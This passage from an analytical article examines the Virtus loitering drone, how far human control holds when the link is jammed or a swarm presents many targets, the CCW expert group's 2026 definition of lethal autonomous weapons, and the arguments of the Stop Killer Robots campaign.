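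That safeguard would let an enemy who could jam the link from more than one kilometre away stop every attack on that target, which is the problem Seibel wanted autonomy to solve. A longer limit would defeat more jammers but leave more time for the scene to change. A sensible compromise would be to vary the limit, with several minutes for a gun in a forest and a few seconds for a vehicle in a town. This would work only if the operator chose the limit carefully before the link failed.

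Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University Munich, who has worked as an expert in the UN negotiations, told Wiegold that the paper makes clear that loitering munitions pose no control problem if soldiers use them correctly. The two host a podcast together, as Wiegold disclosed. Sauer's conclusion is reasonable for a drone that homes in on a target a person chose. But correct use would have to include the limits on time and area, and the Bundeswehr has not published what limits it sets for Virtus or what the drone does when it loses its link.

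The ministry's guidelines are looser than the proposals in the Bundestag paper. They call for limits on duration and area but allow the commander to specify types of target. If jamming began before anyone had seen the tank, the paper's conditions would rule out a strike, but the ministry's might permit it.

A lost link also makes it harder to determine afterwards who was responsible. For safety-critical uses, BMVg requires a complete record of how the system reached its decisions. But the drone cannot transmit that record while the link is down, and the impact may destroy its own copy. If it hit a bus, investigators might have the approval and the wreck but no record of the five minutes in between.

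### Twelve targets in a minute

In a swarm attack, the operator may run out of time even if the link works. If the software finds twelve vehicles and one operator has a minute to approve the strikes, that leaves five seconds for each. This example is also hypothetical and doesn't describe actual use of Virtus.

The operator can press a button twelve times in a minute, so a human would be in the loop, with five seconds for each decision. That may be long enough to recognise a tank in an open field, but hardly long enough to notice that a vehicle under a camouflage net is an ambulance, or to weigh a tank's military value against the danger to a family in the house beside it.

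The operator's job is also harder than checking twelve unrelated pictures. If the software were right 95 percent of the time, to take an illustrative figure, and its errors were independent, there would be a 46 percent chance that at least one of the twelve targets was wrong. The operator has to find any errors in a series that is mostly correct, and people who repeatedly see a machine get things right tend to stop checking.

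More operators would help. If a proper look takes 20 seconds, four operators could check twelve targets in a minute, but the army would lose some of the personnel savings that made the swarm attractive.

Approving the vehicles as a group may sometimes be better. If all twelve are tanks in a column on an empty road, the operator could spend the whole minute on one decision and check the surroundings carefully. In a town with civilian traffic, a single approval for everything in the area would be reckless. Seconds per target is a poor measure of control without knowing how varied the scene is.

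The software may divide the attack among the drones without undermining a person's approval. If one drone is shot down and another attacks the tank it was assigned, the person has still chosen the target. If the swarm instead attacks a vehicle it has just found in place of a tank already destroyed, the approval no longer covers that attack.

German policy gives little guidance on how many targets one person may approve at a time. The AfD described future swarms too large for significant human control and asked whether defences against them would become less effective. The Bundesregierung saw no such danger and replied that the Bundeswehr always uses AI within the law and its rules of engagement, but it did not specify a limit on approvals.

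### The swarm exercise of spring 2026

In spring 2026, the Bundeswehr tested swarms with Stark's equipment. According to Stark, the exercise combined Virtus and Minerva with the Vector reconnaissance drone. The Bundeswehr wants a swarm capability it can use and expand by 2027. Stark said the systems had performed reliably "in battlefield conditions", but it did not give the number of drones, targets or hits. The Bundeswehr does not appear to have published its own account.

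The aviation blog MiGFlug gave a much more dramatic version in *Germany’s STARK Drones Now Hunt as a Pack* (2026). It reported that twelve Virtus drones divided up seven mock vehicles and attacked them "without a single human in the targeting loop", after a person had supposedly set only the area and the types of target. No official source supports this account. The blog also wrongly places Stark, which is based in Berlin, in Munich.

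It names Defence Blog, a trade news site, among its sources. But Defence Blog's *Bundeswehr tests AI drone swarms with STARK loitering munitions* mentions neither the twelve drones nor the absence of a human. It describes, in general terms, a system in which software could "authorize and direct the strike". There the writer is explaining how such technology saves time, not reporting who approved the strikes in the exercise.

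Even if the blog's version were true, the Bundeswehr would not necessarily have broken its guidelines. The ministry might accept little human participation on a test range without civilians, and the area and types of target are among the limits it wants people to set. But it also wants people to take part in selecting targets "whenever possible", and they presumably could have done so on a range with working links.

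## Virtus in the UN talks and the demands of Stop Killer Robots

German guidelines do not bind a Ukrainian or British unit that flies Virtus, but an international treaty could set the same limits for every country that joined it. States have discussed such rules in Geneva for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW, a 1980 treaty, has separate protocols for particular weapons, including one that bans blinding lasers.

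### How the talks work

A Group of Governmental Experts, many of them diplomats, drafts texts, and a review conference held about every five years decides what to do with them. The 2016 conference created the group, which by 2023 had concluded that states should limit the types of targets lethal autonomous weapons attack and how long and how widely they operate, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

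In 2023 states asked the group for "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a nonbinding declaration, so governments that wanted a treaty could work on the same draft as those that opposed one. They did so for 30 days of formal meetings over three years, under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch.

The group adopts a text only if no state objects, which gives the most power to the state least concerned about the talks failing. Suppose a hundred states want a paragraph requiring that an operator can always call off a drone, and one state objects. If the talks collapse, the hundred lose three years of work and the one state keeps the freedom it already had, so the hundred will usually give up the paragraph. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, one of the most prominent criticisms of the group is that this rule lets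 a state block progress.

The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (2025) stated that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A government could therefore accept a sentence in December and reopen it on the last day of the talks, when other governments had no time left to argue.

The consensus rule does keep the countries that build these weapons in the talks. A treaty signed only by states without attack drones would change little on a battlefield. Russia, which can veto the result in the CCW, told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the CCW was the best forum for the subject and that discussing it elsewhere would be counterproductive, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

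### The text of September 2026

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after the chair proposed to "stop the clock" that evening so that delegates could finish. The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had agreed, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

Paragraph 25 of the report, UN document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technical components that operate together and are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The legal scholar Aurel Sari quoted and analysed the definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

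According to an automatic United Nations transcript, In den Bosch read out the group's understanding of this paragraph before the adoption. Under that understanding, the definition depends on what a system can do. The group had considered proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. The definition is therefore broader than the German Defence Ministry's, which depends on a weapon's primary purpose.

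In den Bosch also explained that a system is still autonomous if people give it a category of targets in advance and it works out which objects to attack. The definition makes an exception for a specific target or group of targets that people have determined themselves. His example was a particular formation they had identified.

The report requires "control and human judgment" sufficient to comply with the laws of war and specifies how people exercise them, as In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting. People must be able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. Other paragraphs cover responsibility and reducing risks over a weapon's life.

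Governments disagree about how much this requires. Turkey stated for the record that it did not read the text as requiring constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, or as adding anything to existing law. It also said a weapon may perform autonomous functions within mission parameters a person authorised beforehand. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose its form. A government with either view could send a Virtus to hunt for tanks and say it was following the text.

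Austria complained afterwards that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

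The draft definition of December 2025 described a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components that could engage a target. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, South Korea suggested adding "with lethal force" in the final week to accommodate other delegations. Ireland objected that this would upset a compromise, and Panama said that the laws of war also protect civilians from injury and protect their property. Israel welcomed a version with the added words. The final text refers to loss of life instead, but a further clause is meant to keep a system within the definition even if a particular strike kills nobody.

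The United States wanted to replace "functionally integrated", and the final text uses "operating together" instead. In den Bosch said the meaning was the same. Sari doubts this and thinks the new phrase could cover much looser networks of sensors and weapons. If Sari is right, the changes made in the last week narrowed the definition in one place and widened it in another.

### The decision of 21 November

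By then, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Austria had warned that another round of discussion alone would not resolve the open issues.

The review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. Countries have two years to develop rules, which could be legally binding or optional, NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules on a short timetable, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report. A diplomat from a country that favours new law called the result "disappointing" but thought it could have been much worse.

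Even a treaty agreed on schedule in late 2028 would bind only the states that ratified it. The Bundeswehr wants to start equipping its brigade in Lithuania with Virtus in 2027. National policies will also change in the meantime. Britain warmly welcomed the September report, but in May 2026 its officials had discussed making human approval of strikes optional.

### Which uses of Virtus the definition covers

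The Bundeswehr describes a use in which a person approves each target. An operator's decision to authorise the dive after looking at the screen counts as intervention, so a drone that cannot dive without this approval falls outside the definition.

But the definition depends on what a weapon can do, and a Stark representative reportedly described manual confirmation on Virtus as an option. If that report is accurate and the drone can strike without confirmation, Virtus is a lethal autonomous weapon system under a literal reading of the definition, even if its operator confirms every strike. Stark could remove it from that category by making the software require confirmation.

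A government that wanted to keep the current drone outside the definition could invoke the exception for specific targets. Delegates discussed this exception with "fire-and-forget" weapons in mind, such as a missile that steers itself after a soldier aims it at a tank. An operator who picks out a howitzer for Virtus does something similar, at least if the rough clicks used over Zaporizhzhia count as choosing a specific target. However, the exception depends on how people plan a particular attack, while the rest of the definition depends on what the machine can do. The two tests therefore give opposite results for a drone that can choose targets but has been given one. In den Bosch asked states to read the sentences "together and consistently", but this does not resolve the conflict.

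The definition applies most clearly when a person approves only an area and a type of target. If a commander orders Virtus to destroy any tank it finds in a valley, the drone determines which tanks to attack, so it falls within the definition as In den Bosch explains it. If a reconnaissance drone has found a column of six tanks and the commander orders an attack on that column, the exception applies.

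For cases between these, a lot depends on word order. Bangladesh wanted the exception to cover "a group of specific targets", meaning that a person had determined each one. The Red Cross and several other delegations also preferred this wording. On the last day the text still had "specific group of targets", which Bangladesh feared could let the system pick individual targets from a broader category. In den Bosch's explanation largely addresses that fear, but it is an oral statement by a chair, and a government could still argue that "the enemy tanks in this valley" are a specific group.

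When Virtus loses contact, it matters whether the drone keeps its old target or finds a new one. If it continues to the tank its operator chose, the exception for specific targets seems to apply. Ireland called this a loophole, arguing that the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. The exception, as In den Bosch explained it, has no limit on time or distance, so it would treat a drone five minutes from its target the same as one ten seconds away.

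The definition would cover a Virtus that could choose a target for itself after losing contact, even on missions where the link never failed, because the definition depends on what a weapon can do. A manufacturer could not avoid it by installing the function as an emergency mode for heavy jamming. There is no public evidence that Virtus has such a mode.

The weapon to examine may also be a network rather than a single drone. A Vector could find a vehicle, Minerva could assign the vehicle to a Virtus, and the Virtus could attack it. Sari argues that in such networks, which combination of systems counts as the weapon may change with each attack. A literal reading of the definition could then cover the Vector as well, although it carries no warhead, and states might have to review its legality as part of a weapon. However, SIPRI concluded that an earlier draft of the definition did not cover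 software that only recommends targets to a person.

The definition determines which weapons the paragraphs on human control apply to. Meeting it does not make a weapon illegal, and those paragraphs are not a treaty.

### What Stop Killer Robots asks for

Human Rights Watch (2025), one of the founders of Stop Killer Robots, describes it as a coalition of more than 270 non-governmental organisations in 70 countries. The campaign's demands are general, and neither it nor its German members appear to have singled out Stark or Virtus.

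Stop Killer Robots wants a legally binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that people cannot meaningfully control, and would regulate the rest. In August 2026, the campaign urged states to use the review conference to move towards such a treaty (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). In a working paper the same month, the International Committee of the Red Cross similarly proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks (ICRC, 2026). The restriction would rule out using them against a farmhouse, which becomes a military target only if soldiers use it.

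Under rules like these, a Virtus that searched for tanks by itself would probably be regulated rather than banned, even though a hit would kill the crew. If the same drone carried a fragmentation warhead and searched for soldiers, it would be illegal. A Virtus whose operator approved each strike could meet the demand for meaningful human control, but approval alone would not be enough.

The campaign insists on a treaty because governments can drop a voluntary commitment whenever it becomes inconvenient. Governments can also leave a treaty, though it is harder. Lithuania, where the first Virtus drones are to be stationed, withdrew in 2025 from the treaties banning cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines because it feared Russia, which had never joined either. Supporters can reply that most members of both treaties have stayed, and that the bans made these weapons disreputable even in some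 countries that are not members.

The campaign objects on moral grounds to a machine deciding to kill a person. It calls the process digital dehumanisation: sensors reduce a person to data, software compares the data with a pattern, and the person dies without anyone having considered whether they should. But an artillery crew firing at map coordinates doesn't consider its victims individually either, and few people think a soldier killed by a shell has suffered a special indignity. The campaign can answer that the gunners at least decided to fire at that place at that time. This difference is real, but a commander who sends a drone into a valley for 40 minutes has also decided something about place and time. The objection is therefore more convincing against a drone that hunts people for hours than against one that looks for tanks in a small area.

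The argument about responsibility is more practical. Human Rights Watch points out that it is hard to convict an operator for the unpredictable actions of a machine the operator could not understand, and also hard to sue programmers and developers. Austria, Costa Rica and other states share the concern. Defenders of these weapons can reply that somebody always launches the drone. A commander who sends it into a busy town knowing that it often confuses buses with trucks has acted recklessly, and courts could treat this like reckless shelling. If the drone had passed its tests and made a rare mistake, perhaps nobody would be guilty, but the same is true when a gunner makes an honest mistake.

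That reply works only if the commander could have known how often the software fails. It is much weaker for a drone whose maker updates its recognition software every few months. Requiring approval doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because an operator with five seconds per target may be blamed for an error that nobody could have noticed in that time.

The campaign argues that autonomous weapons endanger civilians because machines miss things a soldier may notice, such as that the men beside a truck are surrendering or that a vehicle under a net is a tractor. If the software mistakes a certain tractor for a howitzer, every drone running the same version will too, whereas a hundred soldiers would not all make that error.

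Russia told the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce the harm of war, a view Seibel shares. Russia offered no figures, but there are some grounds for the claim. Drones don't get tired, frightened or vengeful, as soldiers sometimes do. An engineer who finds the tractor error can also correct it in every drone at once, which nobody can do with soldiers. Whether drones would kill fewer civilians depends on their error rates in combat. A low rate would weaken this part of the campaign's case, but not Hehir's warning about targeted killings.
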